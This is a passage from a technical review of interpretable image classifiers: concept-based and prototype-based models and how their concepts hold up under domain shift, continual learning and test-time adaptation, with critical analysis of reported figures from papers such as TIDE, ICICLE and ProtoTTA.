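These are large gains. On PACS, Agarwal and colleagues added the components one after another:

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy when trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.35% | 33.65% |
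| With concept labels | 49.71% | 33.81% |
| With the alignment loss | 49.93% | 34.27% |
| With the contrastive loss | 73.67% | 65.37% |
| With correction at test time | 80.02% | 74.36% |

The alignment loss, which directly trains the model to use the right regions, adds only 0.22 points to accuracy. Either the heat maps did not improve much in the new domains, or better heat maps do little for accuracy by themselves. Comparing the heat maps with part labels would show which explanation is right.

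The contrastive loss adds 23.7 points. The gain may come from the part maps it uses, but it may also come from the altered copies it introduces, which include blurred images, images with fewer colours, and outlines from an edge detector. The outlines could help because an outline of a photographed dog looks rather like a sketch of a dog. The ablation doesn't test the same loss and copies with whole-image features, so it can't show how much of the gain is due to the parts.

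### Concept signatures and correction at test time

After training, TIDE stores a signature for each concept, the average of its feature vectors over all source images that contain it. A signature is an average, like a class-mean prototype, but it describes a part rather than a whole class. It doesn't correspond to a single training patch that could be shown to the user.

For a test image, the model predicts a class and computes a heat map for each of that class's concepts. It uses the heat maps to form concept vectors and compares them with the signatures. If the cosine similarity for any concept is below 0.9, TIDE treats the prediction as a possible mistake. It masks the region that led to the predicted class, predicts again from what remains, and checks the concepts of the new class. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, keeping the earlier masks.

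In one example, the model mistakes a person for a guitar. The picture has no strings or knobs, so the heat maps for these concepts fall on the person's legs or the background, and the concepts' vectors don't match the signatures. TIDE then masks the misleading region and predicts again.

The printed algorithm starts a correction when any one concept fails the check, and ends it as soon as one concept of the new class passes. If no concept passes within ten rounds, it returns the original prediction. The final label therefore doesn't guarantee that all, or even any, of its concepts match.

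For a model trained on photographs and tested on sketches, Agarwal and colleagues report enough figures to reconstruct most of what happens to 1,000 sketches:

| | Sketches | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts match their signatures | 722 | 677 | 677 |
| At least one concept doesn't match | 278 | 71 | 146 |
| Total | 1,000 | 748 | 823 |

The check is a useful warning because it flags 207 of the 252 initial errors (82%), along with about 9% of the correct predictions. Correction roughly doubles the number of flagged sketches with correct labels, but nearly half of the flagged sketches are still labeled wrong.

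The other 45 errors pass the check, and in some of them a concept has changed meaning. Agarwal and colleagues describe a sketch of an elephant that the model labels a guitar. It takes the lines on the trunk for strings and the dot-like eyes for knobs. The model also labels a cartoon house a person because some of the drawn details resemble eyes and lips. In these cases a concept vector is close to its signature even though the concept is matched to a completely different thing.

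The same could happen under a correct label, for example if the "eyes" of a cartoon person were really two buttons on a coat.

### Does TIDE find the right parts in unseen domains?

The evidence on location again consists of pictures, which show plausible heat maps for the shell and flippers of a painted sea turtle, the roof and windows of a sketched house, and the wheels of a car in a cluttered street. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often the heat maps highlight the wrong place.

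They also use t-SNE to plot the concept vectors of photographs together with those of sketches, cartoons or paintings. With the contrastive loss, vectors for "mouth" from both domains lie together, apart from those for "horns". This is a better test than a plot of whole-image features, because it checks whether the same part lands in the same region of feature space. But according to the paper, these vectors come from the formula that uses the DIFT maps, so the plots show only that the features are similar once DIFT has located the mouth. They don't show that the model can locate the mouth itself.

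Agarwal and colleagues had DIFT maps for every domain, although they trained only on those from the source. They could have calculated an overlap score for each concept in each target domain by putting the model's heat map for the concept into their own overlap formula, in place of the heat map for the class. DIFT's errors would limit how far one could trust these scores, but checking a sample by hand would help.

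There is good reason not to take correct location for granted, even without a change of domain. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared the peaks of bird concepts with the marked parts, using only cases where the concept was present and the model had predicted it. The models had learned from concept labels without any information about location:

| Share of peaks near the right part | Labels made for each photograph | One set of labels per species |
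|---|---|---|
| Head concepts | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Body concepts | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Tail concepts | 0.08 | not reported |
| Leg concepts | 0.04 | not reported |

With one set of labels per species, the peaks were strongly biased towards the head. A stricter test checked whether a peak lay closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute, such as a second black part. The result was 0.519, close to chance, and labels for each photograph raised it only to 0.569. A model can thus correctly predict that a bird has a black tail using evidence from the head. This supports training with part maps, as TIDE does, but it also shows why researchers have to measure location separately.

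### How the two approaches compare

Both papers test the same 12 transfers on Office-Home. The following figures average the three target domains for each source.

| Source domain | TCPL | TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| Clip art | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| Product pictures | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| Real-world photographs | 77.3% | 73.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 74.0% |

TIDE does about as well with a smaller network and no target images, but the near tie doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The set-ups must differ in other ways, because ordinary training reaches 54.0% with a ResNet-18 in one paper and only 46.1% with the larger ResNet-50 in the other.

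TCPL and TIDE differ more clearly in what they need. TCPL needs unlabelled images from the target domain and must be retrained for each new domain, but it can learn what a wheel looks like there if enough pseudo-labels are right. TIDE works for domains that nobody anticipated, but it needs parts that a language model can name and a diffusion model can draw. Any mistakes in its maps, which all derive from one generated picture per class, also carry over to the trained model.

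TCPL's final prototypes are exact copies of training features, so a user can always see an example. But the prototypes have no names, so someone who sees a highlighted region can decide afterwards what it stands for. TIDE's concepts are easier to test because they are named first. If the heat map for "beak" falls on a branch, for example, the heat map is wrong.

Neither method comes with a proof about parts. Xu and colleagues, who train with concept labels from people, do prove a bound, but it covers only the class error in the target:

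$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S^{c}(h)+\tfrac12\, d(S,T)+\eta^{c}+R\cdot\mathbb{E}_S\left[\|\hat c-c\|_2\right]$$

The first term is the source error when the model receives the true concepts, d is the distance between the domains, and η^c is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on both. The last term, which includes a constant R, measures the error of the predicted concepts ĉ only on source images, as the subscript in E_S indicates. A model could therefore make every term small and still predict the wrong concepts in the target, as long as the class labels were correct.

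### Newer methods

Several later methods need no target images or part maps, but most are still evaluated by class labels. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a second network to mark the regions that matter for the task and aligns the classifier's heat map with them. On VLCS, a model trained on LabelMe photographs reached 96.63% accuracy on Caltech101 photographs, against 91.92% for the best competitor. The paper attributes this to features that stay the same across domains, which is possible, but accuracy alone doesn't establish it. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* fine-tunes a separate model for each domain, so its comparison can't show whether a single prototype keeps its meaning across them.

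Some concepts may transfer in only one direction. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested transfer between sets of simple synthetic images. When a model moved from plain objects to textured ones, concepts such as shape adapted, but accuracy on colour fell to 22%. Transfer from textured to plain objects was robust. With further training, a model could move from flat images to three-dimensional ones, but the reverse, which removes shading and other depth cues, failed. Moving from photographs to line drawings also removes information, so success from drawings to photographs would not guarantee success the other way.

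*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) separates what a part is from how it looks. The model assigns every location in an image to exactly one of 1,024 concepts, with at most 16 concepts per image. A second code records how the location differs from the concept's usual appearance, for example which type of wheel it shows. In principle, a drawn wheel and a photographed one could share a concept and differ only in the second code, but nothing in the training requires this.

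The test of the concepts is to take an image region that shows some part and search other images for the same part. On the bird photographs, the first result was correct up to 5.9 percentage points more often than with competing methods that also learn without labels. The searches go from one kind of animal to another, but not from one domain to another. Searching a set of sketches with a region from a photograph would be a simple extension.

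Suitable images may soon be available. In *FoCUS*, Rathore, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made painted and sketched versions of the bird photographs used for consistency scores, and of two datasets of cars and aircraft. An image generator redraws each photograph, following its outlines to keep the parts in place. Their method learns parts from source images alone and is meant to rely more on contours and layout than on colour. They report gains of 2.07 to 9.68% over three groups of earlier methods, but these are for sorting images into known and new classes, not for finding the same parts.

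The dataset could be more useful here than the method. The bird photographs already have 15 marked parts, and the same marks apply to the redrawn versions if those preserve the layout. A person would have to check a sample, since image generators can move or drop small parts. Researchers could then compute part retention for 200 species without new annotation, both for a prototype model trained on photographs alone and for one trained with TCPL's losses. Rathore and colleagues say they will release the images once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

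## What happens to a prototype when the network is updated after training?

TCPL and TIDE both finish training before anyone uses the model. People often update networks later to add new classes or adapt them to pictures from a new camera. Such an update can change what a prototype matches, even in the old photographs, because the stored vector stays the same while the network's features change.

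Suppose a head prototype has the vector (1, 0). In the photograph it came from, the head patch has the same features, (1, 0), and a patch of bark has (0, 1). After the network is updated, the head patch has features (0.4, 0.9) and the bark patch has (0.8, 0.3). The squared distance from the prototype to the head patch grows from 0 to 1.17, and the squared distance to the bark patch shrinks from 2 to 0.13. The prototype now matches the bark, but users still see a picture of a head beside it.

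Class-mean prototypes have the same problem. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) defines prototype drift as the gap between a class's stored average and the average the updated network would produce. Without the old images, nobody can compute the new average directly.

### How ICICLE measures and limits drift

*ICICLE* studies this problem with part prototypes on the bird photographs. It splits the 200 species into 4, 10 or 20 groups and trains a modified ProtoPNet on one group after another, without access to photographs from earlier groups. Every group has its own prototypes, ten per species, but all groups share a ResNet-34 backbone that keeps changing. The old prototype vectors can change too.

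The paper defines interpretability concept drift as the average change in a prototype's similarity map:

$$ICD = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left|a_{ij}-b_{ij}\right|$$

Here a_ij is the prototype's similarity to position (i, j) before the model learns a new group, b_ij is the similarity afterwards, and the grid has H × W positions. The formula printed in the paper computes both similarities from the same features, so it would miss a change in the backbone. According to the accompanying text, however, a_ij comes from a copy of the model saved before the update.

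The amount of drift does not show whether the match has moved. Suppose a prototype's similarity to a bird's head falls from 4.0 to 3.0, its similarity to the wing rises from 0.5 to 3.5, and the other 47 positions stay the same. The peak moves from the head to the wing, and the drift is 4/49, or about 0.08. If all 49 similarities instead fell by 0.1, the drift would be higher, at 0.1, but the peak would stay on the head.

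To limit drift, the model pays a penalty during training whenever its old prototypes respond differently to the new images:

$$L_{IR} = \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left|a_{ij}-b_{ij}\right|$$

The mask S is 1 where the old model found the highest similarity and 0 elsewhere. In the experiments, it covers only the best position in the 7 by 7 grid, so similarities at other positions can change without penalty. If the similarity at the head stays at 4.0 while the similarity at the wing rises from 0.5 to 5.0, the penalty is zero even though the peak has moved from the head to the wing.

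The penalty applies to similarity scores because they barely change when a feature is far from matching a prototype, so the network can freely change features that no old prototype matches well. With four groups, penalizing changes in similarity gave an average accuracy of 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for changes in distance and 50.7% for changes in the features themselves. These figures assume that the model is given each bird's group.

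The paper then measures how much a prototype's highlighted region overlaps with its original region after later updates. An overlap of 1 means the region is unchanged.

| Method | What it tries to preserve | First group | Second group | Third group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.151 |
| LWF | Class outputs | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.077 | 0.188 |
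| LWM | Class outputs and attention maps | 0.332 | 0.312 | 0.322 | 0.325 |
| EWC | Weights that mattered for earlier groups | 0.192 | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.334 |
| ICICLE | Prototype similarities | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.728 |

The mean appears to give the first group more weight because its prototypes go through three later updates. If every region were a square that moved sideways, means of 0.151, 0.334 and 0.728 would correspond to shifts of about 74%, 50% and 16% of its width. But a mean of 0.728 could also come from 73% of the regions staying exactly in place and the rest moving somewhere else entirely, and the two cases can't be told apart without part labels.

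Overlapping maps did not prevent forgetting. In one run, accuracy on the first group fell from 80.6% to 51.4% as the model learned the other three groups, even though it was given each bird's group. Overlap measures where a prototype matches, not how strongly, so two sparrows' prototypes can both stay on the head while their scores change order.

Freezing the backbone is a strong alternative that prevents any drift in the old prototypes. With four groups, it averaged 56.0%, compared with 65.4% for ICICLE, 44.5% for EWC and 22.9% for plain fine-tuning. On the first group alone, freezing scored 80.6% and ICICLE 52.3%. ICICLE's higher average comes from the later groups, which a frozen backbone learns less well.

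### Newer work on the same problem

*CIP-Net* (Di Valerio, Proietti and colleagues, 2025) builds on PIP-Net and uses one set of prototypes for all groups. It penalizes changes in the activations of frequently used prototypes, and the penalty is stronger for prototypes that have a large weight for some earlier class. At the end of training, accuracy on the first of four groups was 83% with this penalty and 14% without it.

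CIP-Net averaged 77.2% over the four groups, nearly 12 points more than ICICLE. Much of that lead probably comes from its newer backbone, a ConvNeXt, because CIP-Net averaged 67% with a ResNet-34. Even with the ResNet-34, it scored 74% on the first group, compared with 52% for ICICLE.

Di Valerio and colleagues show that average activations change little as the model learns new groups, but they don't measure which parts the prototypes match. They also note that frequently used prototypes may represent backgrounds such as sky or sea. A sea prototype can help identify seabirds, so the penalty may preserve it.

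### A stable map can be stably wrong

Some methods save a model's heat maps and later train the model to reproduce them. In *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) object that the saved maps are a poor reference if the model was already relying on the wrong part of the image. If it was using leaves to recognise a bird when the map was saved, later training reinforces its reliance on leaves.

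The same objection applies to ICICLE's penalty, which takes its target from the previous version of the model. The objection matters even more when the domain changes. Adding new bird species keeps the model in the same domain, since the old and new images are all photographs of birds. If someone used the penalty while adapting a model from renderings to clip art, it would preserve whatever the old prototypes matched in the clip art before adaptation. For example, a wheel prototype that matched the road in clip art before adaptation would have to keep matching it.

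Elisha and colleagues use other models to choose the image regions that the classifier should focus on. A language model lists visual features for each class, such as "curved beak", and a segmentation network finds them in the images. Training then concentrates the classifier's heat map on these regions. But the method merges all the regions for a class into one mask, so it discourages the heat map's shifts from the beak to the leaves but not from the beak to the wing.

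Studies of test-time adaptation also show that explanations can stay stable while predictions get worse. Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, using only the unlabelled images it receives. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compared heat maps for the same tissue images before and after adaptation, in 2,958 runs. Its stability index is 1 when the map does not change.

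One method, T3A, updates a template for each class and leaves the backbone alone. Its heat-map index was 1.000, but its AUC, which measures how well a model separates the classes, fell by 0.134 on average. Another method, CoTTA, changed the heat maps, with an index of 0.900, while AUC rose by 0.001. In 54 runs, AUC barely changed but the model's confidence became a clearly worse guide to its accuracy. Nearly all of these runs used methods that leave the backbone alone. The heat maps explain whole decisions, so they don't show what happened to individual prototypes.

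### ProtoTTA: adapting a prototype model during use

Abootorabi and colleagues' method, ProtoTTA, uses prototype scores to guide test-time adaptation. It changes the network, whereas TIDE's test-time correction masks parts of an image. It works on an already trained model and needs no source images.

For each batch of 128 images, the method takes these steps:

1. It computes the prototype similarities and gives each image a pseudo-label.
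2. It keeps only images whose highest prototype similarity exceeds a threshold. An optional second filter requires a confident class prediction.
3. For these images, it makes the similarities to prototypes of the pseudo-labelled class more decisive.
4. It updates a small part of the network once and moves on to the next batch.

The third step uses binary entropy. If a prototype's cosine similarity to its match is s, the method first maps it to a value between 0 and 1, s̄ = (s + 1)/2, and then computes

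$$H(\bar s) = -\bar s\log\bar s-(1-\bar s)\log(1-\bar s)$$

This is highest, at 0.69, when s̄ is 0.5, and falls towards 0 as s̄ approaches either 0 or 1. A cosine of 0.6 gives s̄ = 0.8 and an entropy of 0.50, while a cosine of 0.8 gives s̄ = 0.9 and an entropy of 0.33. The full loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R} c_i\sum_{p\in P_{\hat y_i}} w_p\,H(\bar s_{ip})$$

R is the set of images that pass the filter, c_i is the model's confidence in image i, and w_p is the prototype's weight for the pseudo-labelled class. The inner sum includes only that class's prototypes. Each prototype has its own entropy term because several can match at once, such as one for a bird's head and another for its wing.

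The prototype vectors stay the same. In the main model, a vision transformer, the updates change only the scale and shift values of the normalization layers and the biases of the attention layers. This restricted update gave 60.12% accuracy on corrupted bird photographs, while updating all the adjustable parameters gave 51.86%, practically the same as no adaptation. Without the image filter, accuracy was 56.33%. The weights c_i and w_p together added less than 0.1 points to accuracy.

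### Results on corrupted birds

The birds come in 13 corrupted versions, and Abootorabi and colleagues reset the model before each one. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 60.1% on average and improved on every corruption, but by very different amounts:

| Type of corruption | Without adaptation | ProtoTTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40.5% | 55.7% | 15.2 |
| Blur | 40.9% | 45.0% | 4.1 |
| Fog, frost and brightness | 58.1% | 65.7% | 7.6 |
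| Contrast, distortion, compression and pixelation | 64.1% | 67.9% | 3.8 |

Noise and blur did similar damage at first, but adaptation recovered much less of the loss from blur. Abootorabi and colleagues call blur the hardest corruption for prototype-based image classifiers and suggest that these models depend on fine local detail. That fits the evidence on texture, since blur removes the detail that a texture prototype needs. But for a ProtoPNet on prostate tissue, accuracy after adaptation was lower with reduced contrast than with either kind of blur.

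Other adaptation methods achieved much of the same gain on birds. Tent makes the class prediction more confident, and EATA adds a filter and a penalty that limits forgetting:

| Method | Accuracy | Activation consistency | Prototype alignment | Same label as on the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.9% | 88.2 | 70.8 | 54.1% |
| Tent | 54.0% | 88.3 | 59.1 | 46.5% |
| EATA | 58.9% | 91.3 | 81.1 | 66.5% |
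| ProtoTTA | 60.1% | 91.9 | 82.6 | 68.7% |

ProtoTTA leads EATA by only 1.2 points, although EATA needs about 2,000 source images. On the prostate tissue, ProtoTTA reached 55.2%, while SAR, another adaptation method, reached 55.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from careful test-time adaptation in general, and less from prototypes.

The figures in Tent's row are inconsistent. The reported spread in label agreement between corruptions is 30 points, which is more than is possible given Tent's accuracies on the 13 corruptions. The accuracy and the other measures probably come from different runs, so the row is weak evidence that accuracy can rise while prototype alignment falls.

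### What the interpretability measures show

Activation consistency is the cosine similarity between the prototype scores for clean and corrupted images. Because this cosine is uncentred, a rise from 88.2 to 91.9 is hard to interpret without the value for images of two unrelated birds.

Two other experiments show that activation consistency is only loosely related to performance. On corrupted photographs of dogs, SAR had the highest consistency, 93.8, but lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 42.9%. On the prostate tissue, ProtoTTA raised accuracy from 31.6% to 55.2% while consistency fell from 88.8 to 87.7.

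Prototype alignment measures what share of an image's highest prototype activations comes from prototypes of the image's true class. Each activation is first multiplied by the size of the prototype's weight for that class. If, after weighting, two prototypes of the correct species contribute 3 and 2, and a prototype of another species contributes 1, the alignment is 5/6, or 83%.

This measure shows whether the evidence comes from the right species. Abootorabi and colleagues say it confirms that the model is "right for the right reasons", but alignment would tend to rise with accuracy anyway, because the class totals depend on the same activations. Neither measure shows which part a prototype matches.

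The text experiment is even harder to interpret. The model learned to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews using 50 prototypes, each shown to users as short snippets of text. The researchers then tested it on Amazon reviews with typing errors and with swapped or missing letters. Accuracy was 91.97% on clean Amazon reviews and 80.81% on corrupted ones, and adaptation raised accuracy on the corrupted reviews to 81.33%. Activation consistency was 17.9 before adaptation and 18.2 after.

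The published label agreement between clean and corrupted reviews, 50.7%, is impossible if the accuracies of 91.97% and 80.81% describe the same reviews. The model would have to label both versions correctly for at least 91.97 + 80.81 − 100 = 72.8% of them, so its labels would agree at least that often. Comparing each clean review with an unrelated corrupted one could produce an agreement near 50%. If that happened here, the consistency figure of 18 is also wrong, and it isn't evidence that the prototypes respond almost completely differently to corrupted reviews.

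### The vision-language grader

Abootorabi and colleagues also used the grader described earlier, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, to score explanations from 1 to 5 before and after adaptation. The average score rose from 4.14 to 4.30 for whether the highlighted region was a meaningful part, from 3.66 to 3.86 for resemblance to the prototype, and from 3.53 to 3.78 for overall quality. With 100 images, each average has a standard error of about 0.1, so these gains are suggestive at best.

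Across all the methods, the grader's overall score correlated with prototype alignment at 0.53, which the paper treats as validation of the alignment measure. But the correlation was only 0.32 for the question about the highlighted region, the one closest to asking where the prototype matched. Alignment therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in those ratings.

Correct predictions could also produce much of the overall correlation. When the model picks the right species, more of its active prototypes belong to that species, and their pictures are likely to look more like the bird. For ProtoTTA, the average overall score was 4.62 on correctly classified images and 3.78 on all images. Calculating the correlation on correctly classified images alone would show whether alignment is still related to explanation quality when the prediction is right.

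### Are sharper activations better?

ProtoTTA relies on the idea that a corrupted image leaves the model unsure which prototypes match, and that making the similarities more decisive restores the right matches. But binary entropy measures only how decisive a similarity is. Suppose the model mistakes a noisy picture of a cowbird for an auklet, and an auklet beak prototype matches a patch of noise with a cosine of 0.6. Raising the cosine to 0.8 lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.33, just as it would if the patch really showed an auklet's beak.

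The loss strengthens even fairly weak false matches. Abootorabi and colleagues describe a cosine near 0 as noise that the method should suppress, but the entropy is symmetric around 0, so the loss pushes a cosine of −0.1 down and a cosine of 0.1 up.

The image filter helps only if false matches are weaker than true ones. In one of the paper's example images, EATA strongly activates prototypes of the wrong species, and a filter based on high similarity would accept such an image. The paper reports that ProtoTTA updates on 58% of the images, but not how many of their pseudo-labels are correct.

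Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that sharpening class predictions by entropy minimization can make a model assign nearly every image to one class. They tested a model on ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial fog. Before adaptation, it labelled 25.5% of the images as geysers, although the true share was 0.2%. After entropy minimization, that figure rose to 99.3%. Fog probably makes many scenes look like steam, and each update made the model more confident in that mistake.

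The same kind of training helped when the shift was milder. A model trained on tissue images from one hospital predicted "normal" for 62.8% of the images from a second hospital, where 49.8% were normal. Adaptation lowered the predicted share to 52.4%. At a third hospital, where 49.6% of the images were normal, adaptation raised the predicted share from 85.0% to 100%. Nielen and colleagues conclude that sharpening amplifies an existing bias and leads to collapse when the bias is large. They reduce the problem by giving less weight to images from classes that the model predicts too often.

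ProtoTTA sharpens prototype similarities instead of class probabilities, so it may fail in different ways. It improved performance on all 13 corruptions, so the helpful updates outweighed the harmful ones there. In one example, adaptation corrects the label of a cowbird that the model had classified as an auklet. The loss for that image would have favoured auklet prototypes while the pseudo-label was wrong, so the correction must have come from updates on other images.

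Mistakes could still build up over time. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) warns that noisy pseudo-labels can gradually add errors to a model's parameters. Abootorabi and colleagues ran ProtoTTA on about 5,500 noisy bird photographs without a reset and saw no downward trend in accuracy. This is encouraging, but the test used only one type of corruption. It also tracked only labels, so it could miss a persistent false match if other prototypes kept the label correct.

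Researchers could test for this by separating images with correct pseudo-labels from those with wrong ones, then recording each prototype's match score and position before and after the update. If sharpening reinforces false matches, scores for matches on the wrong part should rise, especially in images with wrong pseudo-labels.

The adapted model should also be tested on the original photographs, because those images pass through the same changed layers. A first check is to run each prototype's training image through the updated network and see whether the original patch is still the best match. This requires no labels, and a model that shows users these pictures must already store at least part of each image. If the best match has moved to another part of the image, the picture no longer shows what the prototype matches, even in the image it came from.
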